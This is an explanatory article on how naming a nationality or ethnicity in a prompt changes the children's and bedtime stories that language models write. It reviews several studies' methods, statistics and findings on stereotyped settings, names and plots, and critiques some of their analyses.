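# How naming a nationality or ethnicity in a prompt changes the stories language models write

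## What is compared when only the named nationality changes?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tend to write different stories when the request names a nationality or ethnicity. To study this, researchers send a model the same request many times, change only the word for the group, and compare the stories. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models* (Bhatt and Diaz, 2024) includes an example in which a request for a children's story "for an American kid" produced a story about Tommy, who finds a shiny red apple while playing in the park of a small American town. When "Indian" replaced "American", the story was about Raj, who plays with his friends near a mango tree in a small village in India.

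A language model writes a different story nearly every time it is given the same prompt, which is the text a person gives it to respond to. The model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to estimate which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next. It builds the story one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, choosing likely tokens more often than unlikely ones. A setting called temperature controls how often the unlikely ones are picked. An early pick affects what follows. Once the boy in the story is named Raj, words that go with that name become more probable, and a run in which he is named Sam may produce a very different story.

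For this reason, a single pair of stories is weak evidence. Tommy's apple might have appeared in the next story for an Indian kid. Researchers collect many stories for each version of the prompt, and the stories from one version make up a condition. Bhatt and Diaz collected five stories for each combination of 35 topics and 193 nationalities, so each nationality has 175 stories from any one model at one temperature.

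### How often people ask chatbots for stories

The most recent large count comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through the company's files and found that writing of all kinds made up 21.4% of what consumers asked for in September 2026, compared with 34.1% in July 2024. The share for fiction must be smaller, because the category also includes editing, translation, summaries and personal messages. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) describes the sample, which covers accounts that individuals manage and excludes enterprise use, such as a publisher generating stories through a company account.

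In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) classified 573,453 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. They found requests for fiction in 34% of them, using a broad definition that includes role-play, fan fiction and erotica. Just 2% of the people who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1%, which is probably a better guide to an ordinary user's habits. Even this figure comes from people who used a free chatbot on a site for machine learning developers, and they are not a representative sample of other people.

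### Four things a cue can describe

An identity cue is a word or phrase in a prompt that names or implies a group. It can describe a character, the story as a whole, the intended reader or the person asking. The table shows five versions of one request, the first without a cue.

| What the cue describes | The request | What the request leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the unmarked request) | Write a children's story about honesty. | Everything except the topic |
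| A character | Write a children's story about honesty with a doctor from Peru in it. | Where the doctor lives, and who else appears |
| The story | Write a Peruvian children's story about honesty. | Whether "Peruvian" refers to setting, author or storytelling tradition |
| The intended reader | Write a children's story about honesty for a Peruvian kid. | Whether the story should have anything to do with Peru |
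| The person asking | I am a Peruvian parent. Write a children's story about honesty. | Whom the story is for and whom it is about |

Bhatt and Diaz used the reader cue. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues, 2026) used it too, with the same 193 nationalities and a longer list of 125 topics. *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) gave the nationality to a character, as in "an American doctor" or "a star student from Iran". Other researchers have asked for a story from each of 236 countries, as in "a Norwegian story", or have written as parents who want a bedtime story. A typical first name can also serve as a cue, without the prompt naming any group.

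A result from one kind of cue may not hold for another, because each cue gives the model a different task. If someone asks for an Indian story and the model writes about a mango tree in an Indian village, it has done roughly what was requested. If the request was for a story that suits an Indian child, the model has assumed that the child wants to read about India, when the child might prefer a story about dinosaurs. A story about a doctor from India could take place in a London hospital. The same count of words such as "mango" would therefore reflect compliance in the first case and a guess about the reader in the second.

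Some questions can be studied with only one kind of cue. Nguyen and colleagues studied which nationalities appear as the helper and which as the person helped. A prompt about a star student from Iran who mentors a struggling classmate sets the mentor's nationality, so the researchers can see whether the model gives the classmate a nationality and, if so, which one. A reader cue doesn't set any character's nationality, so it cannot place a character of a chosen nationality above another.

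Small differences in wording may also matter. "An American doctor" is probably in America, whereas "a doctor from Peru" may well have left Peru. Nguyen and colleagues analysed prompts with the adjective "American" in their first study and used phrases such as "from Canada" and "from Suriname" in their second. The two studies therefore differ in wording, and they also differ in models (five older ones in the first, GPT-4.1 Nano in the second). Comparisons within the second study avoid this problem because all 195 nations appear in the same kind of phrase.

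Some indirect evidence suggests that the form of a test affects its result. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Shieh and Monroe-White in which fill-in-the-blank bias tests did not carry over to open-ended stories. That finding concerns the type of task and doesn't compare the four cues, but it is a reason to check whether the cues give the same results before assuming that they do.

### The unmarked request and other controls

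Finding out which nationality cue changed the stories requires a baseline, which is a set of stories from the same prompt with no group named. Suppose, with invented figures, that a festival appears in 60% of the stories for one nationality and 40% of the stories for another. If the baseline is 40%, the first cue raised the figure and the second had no effect. If the baseline is 60%, the second cue lowered the figure and the first had no effect. If it is 10%, both cues raised the figure, the first more than the second.

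Many comparisons have no baseline prompt that leaves the nationality out. Bhatt and colleagues wrote 24,125 prompts, one for each combination of 125 topics and 193 nationalities, so every prompt named a nationality. This design lets them compare nationalities with one another, as they intended, but it cannot show how far the stories for any nationality are from the model's default. Even if an English-language model writes about America unless told otherwise, its stories for "American" prompts may differ from its default stories, because the word "American" is also a cue. In Bhatt and Diaz's data, "america" is among the words most typical of the stories for American kids, and a writer who took an American setting for granted would have little reason to name the country.

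A prompt that names no nationality isn't neutral either, because the model still has to name the child and choose where the house is. Its choices show which people and places it treats as ordinary.

A fair comparison also keeps the rest of the prompt, including the topic, the same, along with the model version, temperature and maximum length. The output language should stay the same too, which is easy to overlook. Bhatt and Diaz found that without the words "in English", GPT-3.5 often answered in the main language of the country, for instance in Spanish when the prompt said "Mexican". A count of distinctive words would then have mostly reflected the difference between Spanish and English. Bhatt and Diaz therefore added the phrase to every prompt, and Bhatt and colleagues kept it.

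These controls make the prompts less realistic. A one-line prompt measures how a model behaves when the user has said almost nothing else, so the nationality can influence nearly every choice in the story. Gupta and colleagues found that WildChat users often write long and specific prompts, and they criticise research, including some of their own, for relying on short generic ones. One user repeatedly asked for versions of a story about Meredith Lexington, a news editor from Los Angeles who travels back to 1994 to prevent her parents' forced marriage. That request already specifies the names, jobs, city and plot, so a nationality cue would have far less to influence. Bhatt and colleagues describe a similar limit in their own work, which sent one instruction and judged one answer. They leave open how much detail a prompt needs before a model departs from its usual output.

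### Nationality, ethnicity and culture

Terms for groups overlap, so a prompt that names one kind of group can easily suggest another. Nationality means belonging to a state or coming from it. An ethnicity is a group whose members see themselves as sharing ancestry, history and customs, and often a language. Race is a social classification, usually based on appearance and ancestry, and its categories vary from country to country. Religion concerns belief and practice, and language is what a person speaks, often more than one. A Peruvian may be Quechua, Catholic and a speaker of both Quechua and Spanish, while another Peruvian may share only the nationality. "Asian", as in "I am an Asian parent", refers to a continent rather than a nationality, and it often serves as a racial category, especially in the United States.

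When writing a story, the model has to fill in details that the named nationality leaves open. The words that Bhatt and Diaz found most typical of GPT-3.5's stories for Indian kids include "temple", "krishna" and "durga". The last two are names of Hindu deities, though Krishna is also a common personal name. The prompt didn't specify a religion, and India has a very large Muslim population as well as Christians and Sikhs. Bhatt and Diaz observe more generally that characters typically have names from a country's ethnic majority.

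Researchers interested in culture vary the nationality as a stand-in for it, mostly for practical reasons. Lists of countries are easy to find, although they differ in length. Lists of 193 and 195 are close to the number of sovereign states, while a list of 236 must include territories. Bhatt and Diaz mention that data on cultural values exist by country and that earlier studies had made the same choice. Bhatt and colleagues add that a nationality gives each story a clear label, which suits statistical methods that sort texts into classes. Both papers call nationality an imperfect stand-in, and Bhatt and Diaz write that countries "are not monoliths".

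One of their own tests suggests that the link between the texts and a country's culture can be loose. They used two surveys of values: Hofstede's cultural dimensions, which score 94 countries on six scales, and the World Values Survey, from which they took 249 questions for 64 countries. For each nationality, they ranked the other countries once by how similar the model's texts were and once by how close the survey answers were. The two rankings hardly agreed, with correlations typically a little above zero for Hofstede's scales and mostly a little below zero for the World Values Survey. The texts may not follow a country's values, or the surveys may measure those values badly, as critics of Hofstede have long argued, and the test cannot separate these explanations. In either case, a story that changes when the prompt says "Peruvian" shows that the model responds to the nationality, but further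 evidence is needed to show that the story reflects Peruvian culture.

A stereotype is a trait, role or object attached to a group so regularly that it stands for the group's members. A village with a mango tree would become a stereotype if nearly every Indian child in the stories lived in one and hardly any lived in a flat in Mumbai; in a single story, it is just a setting. Representational harm is harm done by how a group is depicted or left out, rather than by the loss of a job, a loan or a service. Nguyen and colleagues use the six forms that Shelby and colleagues listed in 2023: stereotyping a group, demeaning it, erasing it, alienating it, denying people the chance to identify themselves, and treating social categories as if they were facts of nature.

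### Telling a difference from chance

A model writes a different story each time it runs, so stories for two nationalities will differ even if the named nationality has no effect. Bhatt and Diaz therefore also measured how much stories differ when the prompt is identical. They used word edit distance, which is the number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. For all six of their models, stories for different nationalities varied more than repeated stories for the same nationality, and the difference was statistically significant. The named nationality therefore affects the wording, but edit distance doesn't show which words are responsible, so researchers have to examine the words individually to find out.

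Suppose, in the same invented festival example, that the word "festival" occurs in 30 of 50 stories in one condition and 20 of 50 in another. Each story counts only once, because a story about a festival will repeat the word many times.

- The difference is 30/50 − 20/50 = 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.
- Its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary if one repeated the experiment, is √(0.60 × 0.40/50 + 0.40 × 0.60/50) = √0.0096 ≈ 0.098.
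- The 95% interval is 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.098, which runs from about 0.008 to 0.392.

If a researcher repeated the whole experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. The interval here runs from less than 1 point to 39 points. It excludes zero, so by the usual convention the difference is just barely significant at the 5% level. A more cautious test, which corrects for small samples, gives a probability of about 7% for a gap at least this large when the cue makes no difference, so under that test the result is not significant at that level. More stories would narrow the interval. With 120 of 200 against 80 of 200, the percentages are the same, but the interval is roughly 10 to 30 points.

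All this assumes that the researcher planned to test "festival" from the start. Usually nobody knows in advance which words will differ, so the researcher tests a long list. When there is no real difference, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive about one time in twenty. If the list has 200 words and the cue affects none of them, we should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false positives. A table of a dozen "significant" words could then be almost entirely noise. It would probably still look convincing, because a reader who sees "festival", "drum" and "market" next to a country's name can easily think of a reason for each.

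The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 200 words, the threshold becomes 0.025%. With 50 stories in each condition, a word that occurs in 34 stories in one condition and 16 in the other would narrowly miss this threshold, while a word with counts of 35 and 15 would pass. The correction will discard some real differences. A researcher can also use half of the stories to pick out candidate words and test only those words on the other half.

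The problem grows with the number of countries. 193 nationalities form 18,528 possible pairs. If the cue had no effect on the word "festival", we would expect testing every pair at the 5% level to produce about 926 statistically significant differences for that word alone.

Ranked lists of typical words also need careful reading. Bhatt and Diaz scored words by TF-IDF, which is high for words that are frequent in one country's stories and absent from most other countries' stories, and printed the top 15 for several nationalities. A top-15 list always has 15 words, however weak the differences between countries are. "Maple" and "moose" are unsurprising on the Canadian list, but "surgery" on the American list and "snowball" on the Chinese one are harder to explain. A single story with a pet called Snowball might be enough to put that word on the list.

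## Which settings, names and objects appear for each group?

Most of the words that set one nationality's stories apart are characters' names. Bhatt and Diaz's lists of such words from GPT-3.5's stories include Amir and Zahra for Afghan children, Oliver and Emily for British children, Hans and Gretchen for German children, and Tunde and Kemi for Nigerian children. The Nigerian list also includes "simba", the Swahili word for lion and the name of the hero of Disney's *The Lion King*. Few Nigerians speak Swahili, which is an East African language.

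*Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely each word was associated with each group in 5,531 bedtime stories. A ranked list of a group's most typical words doesn't show how strong that association is.

### Bedtime stories for 40 groups of parents

Each prompt in *Biased Tales* comes from an imaginary parent, for example "I am an asian parent. Write a bedtime story for my daughter." The prompt gives the parent one of 28 nationalities, six ethnicities or six religions, or names no group. Rooein and colleagues also varied the parent (mother, father or "parent") and the child (daughter, son or "child"), which makes nine prompts per group. They sent each prompt five times to each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Mistral's Mixtral. This produced 135 stories for each of the 40 groups and another 135 for the prompts that named no group. Of these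 5,535 stories, the researchers removed four that were not in English.

In these prompts the identity cue describes the parent asking for a story. They don't specify whether the child's story should reflect that parent's background, but the stories usually did. In a sample of 100 that the researchers read, 91 referred to the details in the prompt in their opening lines. Most of the other nine seemed British or American, regardless of the prompt.

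For each word, Rooein and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between the word's presence in a story and the group in the prompt. A correlation of 1 means that the word is in every story for that group and in no others, and 0 means that the word and the group are unrelated. The paper prints correlations as percentages, which are easy to misread: "87% desert" doesn't mean that 87% of the stories mention a desert. For a word that is either present or absent, the formula is

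r = (p − q) × √(g(1 − g)) / √(m(1 − m))

where p is the share of the group's stories that contain the word, q is the share of all other stories that contain it, g is the group's share of all stories, and m is the share of all stories that contain the word. Suppose that "desert" occurs in 108 of the 135 stories for one ethnicity (80%) and in none of the 675 stories for the other five. The correlation is then 0.8 × 0.373 / 0.340 ≈ 0.88. If a word occurs in 67% of one ethnicity's stories and 50% of the others, the correlation is only about 0.13.

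The table shows some of the words with the highest correlations, for all three models together.

| Parent in the prompt | Words and their correlations |
|---|---|
| **Ethnicity** | |
| African-American | Kofi 0.54, ancestor 0.43, wisdom 0.19 |
| Asian | Ling 0.53, Mei 0.45, dragon 0.43 |
| European-American | tree 0.19, Leo 0.18, forest 0.18 |
| Latino | Luna 0.28, nestled 0.23, love 0.20 |
| Middle-Eastern | desert 0.87, ancient 0.23, golden 0.23 |
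| White | forest 0.24, Lily 0.22, creature 0.15 |
| **Nationality, grouped by region** | |
| African | vast 0.29, desert 0.21, land 0.20 |
| Asian | forest 0.23, dragon 0.22, village 0.19 |
| European | Luna 0.17, forest 0.13, sparkling 0.10 |
| Middle Eastern | city 0.40, carpet 0.35, ancient 0.28, desert 0.28 |
| North American | Luna 0.22, shimmering 0.11, sparkling 0.11 |
| South American | Luna 0.30, flower 0.12, forest 0.11 |

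The correlations are mostly higher for ethnicities than for regions. One likely reason is that a region combines several nationalities, so a word typical of only one of them counts for less.

Rooein and colleagues write that "forest" is associated with European and American settings. Their results for ethnicity support this, since the word is associated with White and European-American parents. But in their results for nationality, the word correlates more strongly with Asian parents (0.23) than with European ones (0.13).

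Akan families in Ghana traditionally give the name Kofi to boys born on a Friday, and it is uncommon among African Americans. In the stories from one of the three models, the word "Africa" has a correlation of 0.77 with African-American parents. The models seem to have written about African Americans as if they were from West Africa. Luna, by contrast, correlates with parents from three continents and with atheist parents (0.31). The name means "moon" in Spanish and Italian, so it suits a bedtime story, and the models probably use it when the prompt doesn't suggest another name.

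Dragons also appear when the cue describes a character instead of a parent. Lim (2024), in *The African Woman is Rhythmic and Soulful*, an undergraduate dissertation at University College London, asked GPT-4 for stories with ordinary premises, such as two people called Rebecca and John who find a mysterious item in their attic. Lim reports that when the word "Chinese" was in the prompt, the stories centred on dynasties, dragons and traditional paintings. This is weaker evidence than the correlations, because Lim ran each experiment ten times but doesn't say how many stories had a dragon. Lim also quotes only a version of the attic prompt without "Chinese". The word appears in a separate request for a story about "a young Chinese girl", so the dragons may have come from that request rather than the attic prompt.

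### Deserts, mountains and villages

Rooein and colleagues had GPT-4o sort every story by location: desert, green landscape (such as forest or hills), mountains, water, magical place or none. Deserts are the setting for 76% of the stories for "Middle-Eastern" parents. They are less common when the prompt names a single country, perhaps because the model associates a country with more particular things. The figure is 61% for Egyptian parents, 53% for Sudanese, 41% for Iraqis and 16% for Iranians. For Iranians, magical places (28%), mountains (26%) and green landscapes (21%) are all more common than deserts.

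All but one of the 135 stories for Tajik parents take place in the mountains. Rooein and colleagues point out that this fits the geography, since Tajikistan has some of the highest mountains in the world. Each story is plausible, but none takes place in a city, so together they leave out a large part of Tajik life. About a million people live in the capital, Dushanbe.

Stories for rich and poor countries alike are often set in villages, including 88% of the Chinese stories, 82% of the Japanese and 78% of the German ones. None of the Japanese stories takes place in a city, although about nine in ten Japanese people live in urban areas. Some of this must come from the genre, since bedtime stories often take place in villages. Comparing them with the 135 stories from the unmarked request could show how much, but Rooein and colleagues don't report those stories' settings separately.

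Cities are most common in the stories for Iraqi parents (46%) and Egyptian parents (32%). These may not be modern cities, since "carpet" and "ancient" are typical words for Middle Eastern nationalities. About 16% of both the Egyptian and the Iranian stories also show wealth, which Rooein and colleagues attribute to princes and other royal figures.

When the prompt says "White", 74% of the stories take place somewhere magical, compared with 41% for European-American parents, 26% for African-American parents and 9% for Middle-Eastern parents. The stories for White parents are usually fairy tales with no real location, while those for Middle-Eastern parents are usually set in a desert. GPT-4o had to choose one type of location per story, so an enchanted forest could count as either magical or green. That may be why "forest" is typical of the stories for White parents even though only 22% of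 them have a green setting. But the difference between 74% and 9% is too large to be explained by how GPT-4o classified enchanted forests.

### How the stories describe the child

Rooein and colleagues also collected the words that describe each story's main character. Two people did this for 1,000 stories and GPT-4o did it for the full set. These words correlate only weakly with nationality. "Wise" has a correlation of 0.10 with African nationalities, "pure" 0.10 and "gentle" 0.07 with Asian ones, and "friendly" 0.07 with European ones. A correlation of 0.07 means that the group accounts for about half a percent of the variation (0.07 squared).

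Ethnicity has a much stronger link to how the main characters are described. The most typical words for African-American parents are "heritage" (0.38) and "proud" (0.34). For Latino parents they are "oriented" (0.27) and "family" (0.25), which presumably come from "family-oriented". Characters for Asian parents tend to be wise, noble and perseverant, and those for Middle-Eastern parents wise and generous. The top word for White parents is "friendly" (0.21), while the top words for European-American parents are "golden" and "blue", probably from descriptions of hair and eyes. Religion also has strong links. For Jewish parents, "heritage" scores 0.48 and "tradition" 0.42.

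Rooein and colleagues conclude from these patterns that stories for non-Western children emphasise heritage, tradition and family far more than stories for Western children, but the evidence is uneven. "Heritage", "tradition" and "family" are typical of the characters in stories for African-American, Latino and Jewish parents, many of whom live in Western countries. None of these words is among the six most typical for any region when the prompt names a nationality. The closest words are "wisdom" for African parents and "ancient" for Middle Eastern ones. The results show an emphasis on heritage more clearly for minorities in the United States than for children in Kenya or Vietnam.

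The child's gender also matters, as characters described as girls have 55% more words about appearance than those described as boys. Later researchers have kept the bedtime-story design. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) extends it to eight languages. For *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) collected 62,873 stories from 16 models for families from 35 countries. They compared stories for daughters and sons within each country, so their main results concern gender, not nationality.

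### Guessing the parent's group from the story

Examining words one at a time may miss patterns that many words form together, so Rooein and colleagues trained a classifier, a small neural network, to guess from a story's text which group the prompt had named. The network received a TF-IDF score for each word but no information about word order. The researchers split the stories into five parts and tested each part with a network trained only on the other four.

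The network guessed the ethnicity correctly for 85.2% of the stories. The majority baseline, which always guesses the most common group, would score 16.7% because the six ethnicities are of equal size. The network therefore avoided (85.2 − 16.7) / (100 − 16.7) ≈ 82% of the baseline's errors. For nationality, it scored 73.2% against a baseline of 30.9%, avoiding about 61% of the errors. It was much worse at guessing whether a mother, a father or a "parent" had asked for the story, scoring 40.9% against a baseline of 33.4%.

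The high accuracy for ethnicity shows that the stories differ in consistent ways, but not that the differences are stereotypes. Rooein and colleagues removed the words "girl", "boy" and "child" before the test, but they left in names such as Kofi and Mei. They don't report removing the names of the groups either, and most stories refer to the prompt's details in their opening lines. A network could score 100% if every story named the child's ethnicity in the first sentence and then continued identically. It could also do very well on varied, accurate stories whose characters had local names. High accuracy also doesn't mean that the plots differ. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, found national symbols attached to much the same plot in stories for 236 countries.

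Stereotypes could be present even if accuracy were low. If a model put both Egyptian and Sudanese children in the desert, the network would confuse the two nationalities because the model had stereotyped them in the same way. A more informative test would be to remove names, places and words for groups, then measure accuracy again.

The result for nationality has a further problem, because stories whose prompts named an ethnicity, a religion or no group seem to have been counted as American, British or Italian. If the network had chosen among 28 nationalities of equal size, the baseline would be 3.6%. The baseline of 30.9% fits a choice among six regions in which Europe has 1,710 of the 5,535 stories. But the four European nationalities in the prompts (British, Italian, German and Russian) should have only 4 × 135 = 540. The percentages for settings fit 720 stories each for American, British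 and Italian parents and 135 for every other nationality. The surplus is 3 × 585 = 1,755 stories, exactly the number whose prompts named no nationality.

The analysis seems to have counted stories with no nationality in the prompt as American, British or Italian. A story for a Buddhist parent might count as Italian, and nothing in its text would help the network guess that. If so, the 73.2% probably understates how recognisable the stories are when the prompt names a nationality. The test for ethnicity doesn't have this problem, since its baseline is exactly what six equal groups would give.

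### Are stories for Italians more varied than stories for Sri Lankans?

The comparison of variety has the same problem. Rooein and colleagues turned each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the similarity between stories for the same group. A lower average means more variety. The average was lowest for Italian parents, at 47%, and highest for Sri Lankan parents, at 61%. The paper's text gives the gap as 17%, but these figures are 14 percentage points apart.

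If the Italian set includes hundreds of stories for Muslim, Latino or atheist parents, it will look varied whatever the model writes for Italians. The results support this explanation. The three nationalities with surplus stories, Italian, American and British, have the most varied sets, both in the combined figures and for each of the three models. The German set has no surplus, and its stories have a similarity of 58%, much closer to the Sri Lankan figure than to the Italian one.

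Without those three nationalities, the range shrinks to 8 points (53% for Indian parents to 61% for Sri Lankan parents). The Sri Lankan stories don't stand out much either, since the Kenyan stories are at least as similar to one another in all three models. Some nationalities may get more repetitive stories than others, but the gap between Italians and Sri Lankans is not good evidence of the size of that difference.

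### Do countries with similar values get similar stories?

A story can contain the right names and foods for a country and still reflect little of how people there think. Bhatt and Diaz found almost no link between stories and survey answers, but how much this means depends on how they measured similarity in each.

For the stories, Bhatt and Diaz used BLEU, a score designed to evaluate machine translation. It measures how many of the words and short word sequences in one text also occur in another. The result depends on which text comes first, so they calculated it both ways and took the average.

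For values, they treated each country's results in a survey as a list of numbers. The difference between countries a and b is the distance between their lists:

d(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)

To compare the ranking by stories with the ranking by values, they used Kendall's tau. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Bhatt and Diaz give an example with four countries. Compared with country A, the stories rank the others B, D, C and the values rank them D, C, B. Three pairs of countries can be checked:

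- B and D are in opposite orders in the two rankings.
- B and C are also in opposite orders.
- D and C are in the same order.

Tau is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. With one pair that agrees and two that disagree, tau is (1 − 2) / 3 ≈ −0.33. Each ranking for Hofstede's 94 countries contains the other 93, which form 4,278 pairs.

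The results for individual countries follow no simple pattern. In GPT-3.5's stories, the correlation is positive for Russia, China and Australia and negative for the United States and Canada. This is the opposite of what one might expect from earlier studies, which found that models know less about non-Western cultures.

But BLEU is a poor way to detect values. Two stories in which a child learns to obey a grandmother could score low because the names and foods differ, while two with opposite morals could score high because both begin "Once upon a time, in a small village". Bhatt and Diaz also tried measures based on meaning, but these missed differences the researchers could see and failed to recognise many culturally relevant words. The weak correlation therefore shows that the wording of the stories doesn't follow the surveys, but their morals still might.

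### Stories written from pictures

Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025), in *Toward Socially Aware Vision-Language Models*, repeated the experiment with models that accept images as well as text. They asked for children's stories "based on the image", each about one of 35 topics and for a child of one of 42 nationalities. Five small open models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, wrote 73,500 stories.

The typical words are again names and familiar national symbols, with more words for relatives and food. For Gemma 3 12B, a model from Google, the Indian list includes "dadi" (grandmother), "diwali" and "ladoos" (a sweet). The Nigerian list has "jollof" (a rice dish), the Polish list "babcia" (grandmother) and "pierogi", and the Egyptian list "pharaoh", "nile" and "pyramids". The American list has "cockroach" and "cockroaches", which probably come from a few odd stories.

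It isn't clear how much of this is due to the nationality named in the prompt. Mukherjee and Ghosh found the pictures by searching Google Images for phrases such as "kindness for a Canadian kid", and one of them chose the picture that fitted best. The nationality therefore changed both the prompt and the picture. A pyramid in a story could come from the word "Egyptian" or from a pyramid in the picture. Using the same picture with different nationalities would separate the two effects.

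The link with values was weak here too. The typical correlation with Hofstede's dimensions was slightly negative for the two Gemma models and about 0.02 for Qwen 2.5 VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The typical correlation with the World Values Survey was close to zero for every model.

Mukherjee and Ghosh also had two people rate 50 stories from each model on scales of up to 10, and they included ratings from another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, in the averages. Gemma 3 12B had the best overall score, with 7.9 for avoiding stereotypes and 8.3 for respectful representation, but only 5.1 for cultural nuance and 4.3 for telling the story from an insider's perspective. The other four models also scored much higher for avoiding stereotypes than for an insider's perspective. The raters judged one story at a time. A single story about a boy by the Nile may seem respectful, but the raters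 could not have seen from it how often the Egyptian stories mention pharaohs.

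## Does the plot change, or only the national details?

A model can change every name, food and tree in a story without changing what happens in it. Bhatt and colleagues call this templated localization. The model uses the same plot for every country and inserts cultural markers, the words that set one nationality's stories apart from the others. In holistic localization, the culture also shapes the plot, values and themes.

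They made up an example of each, for a story about honesty. In the templated example, Mark in Chicago and Biren in Bangalore both receive too much change at a shop and go back to return it. Mark has come from baseball practice and Biren from cricket practice. In the holistic example, Mark still returns extra change, but Biren is an auto-rickshaw driver in Mumbai who is tired and almost home when he notices that his last passenger has left a bag behind. He turns round to take it back.

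Some users may want templated localization. A publisher who needs the same lesson in textbooks for several countries might want only the names and foods to differ, but someone who asks for a Kenyan story probably expects more than new names and foods.

### Fifty stories for each of 236 countries

Rettberg and Wigers looked for a shared plot in stories from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They used the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", changing the adjective for each of 236 countries and territories. In January 2025 they collected 50 stories for each, 11,800 in all. In February they collected another 50 from a prompt that named no country.

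The prompt includes the word "potential" because, in early tests without it, the model often summarised existing novels instead of writing new stories. When the researchers later left it out, the model usually wrote in the country's own language. Even with "potential", most of the French, German and Indonesian stories are not in English, which makes it harder to compare words across countries.

In the typical American story, a woman returns to her small home town after stressful years in a big city. A childhood friend or elderly neighbour tells her about a problem in the town, such as a shrinking population, a drought, or a developer's plan to tear down historic buildings. She organises a community event, the town revives, and she decides to stay.

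The typical Norwegian story takes place in a village by a fjord or mountain. The heroine, who has often just returned from the city, goes into the forest and meets a guardian spirit, who warns her that people and nature are out of balance. She usually brings the community together, as the American heroine does. In one Ghanaian story, young people have forgotten the old ways because of smartphones and the lure of the city, so the main character organises a festival and teaches everyone the traditional dances. In some of the Indian stories, the main character instead wants to leave the village to get an education, though in many of these the character eventually comes back.

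The titles are even more repetitive than the plots. Of the 50 American titles, 23 begin with "The Last Train", and 14 of those are "The Last Train Home". Of the 50 Norwegian titles, 20 are "The Whispering Pines", and 41 contain some form of "whisper", "secret" or "echo". None of the American titles contains any of these words. A title normally comes first, so it can influence the rest of the story. For example, a story called "The Last Train Home" almost has to include a train and a homecoming.

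Some stock words and phrases are typical of one nationality, while others appear in the model's stories more generally. Trains are typical of the American stories. Pines are less specific to the Norwegian ones, since "whispering pines" is also the most frequent noun phrase in the stories for Andorra, occurring 68 times in 50 stories. "Heart" is the most frequent word in the whole collection, and every country's stories contain it or a translation of it.

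People write formulaic stories too. Rettberg and Wigers compare the plot of the generated American stories with that of Hallmark's sentimental television films. They cite a New York Times count of 424 Hallmark and Lifetime holiday films, 40% of which had a main character who returned to her small hometown. The main difference is that the generated stories have almost no romance.

### The Palestinian and Israeli stories

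Olive trees are the central symbol in both the Palestinian and the Israeli stories, but the stories differ in who causes the trouble. In one Palestinian story, a girl called Amal is harvesting olives with her grandmother when Israeli army vehicles approach. Amal and her grandmother hurry away and see soldiers with batons attack a group of young men. The village responds with peaceful marches, olive planting and a festival. The soldiers return with their rifles raised, and the story ends with the conflict unresolved. In another Palestinian story, soldiers force the villagers into a refugee camp, and the villagers go home only after years of protest and a peace agreement.

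Most of the Israeli stories are about friendship between Jews and Arabs. The main character has one parent from each group or makes friends with an Arab neighbour. The opponents are individuals or companies, such as masked people who try to destroy an artwork about peace, or a developer who wants to replace an olive grove with hotels. War is mostly in the background, as a report from somewhere else or a memory of 1948 or the Second World War.

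In these stories, the nationality changes the plot as well as details like names and trees. One Palestinian story ends with soldiers pointing rifles, which makes its plot different from the American one. But the characters in both sets respond much as the American and Norwegian characters do, by holding festivals, making art together and telling stories about their heritage.

Whether these stories all share a plot depends on how abstractly one describes it. The Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp, whom Rettberg and Wigers discuss, described folktales in 1928 as sequences of functions, such as a departure from home or a call for help, which different characters can perform in different tales. In these terms, a drought, a developer and an army patrol are all threats to the community. But a very abstract description also fits many stories by human authors, so it would mean little if it fit nearly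 every generated story. The description of a small place, a lost tradition and a community event is specific enough to be informative, since it doesn't fit every story in the collection.

### Norwegian stories and Norwegian folktales

The generated Norwegian plot is almost the reverse of the one in Norway's best-known folktales. Their hero, Askeladden (the Ash Lad), leaves an oppressive family, beats his opponents with simple tricks, and wins the princess and half the kingdom. Unlike the generated characters, he never thinks of going home, and he doesn't organise festivals. Some details in the generated stories are also wrong for Norway. Many of the heroines are called Freya, a very rare name there, and the stories put deep pine forests beside fjords, where they don't usually grow.

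This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the prompt asked for a Norwegian story, not a folktale. A Norwegian author given the same prompt today might not write anything like Askeladden either. Contemporary Norwegian short stories would be a better comparison. Another option is to ask a model for a folktale.

For *"The Sweetheart in the Forest" and the Synthetic Storytellers*, Refsum (2025) asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude, in Norwegian, for one particular Norwegian folktale and collected 32 tales. In the original, a young woman visits her suitor's house in the forest, hides, and sees him murder another woman. She escapes with the victim's finger, which still has a ring on it. At a feast, she describes what she saw as if it had been a dream, then shows the finger as evidence.

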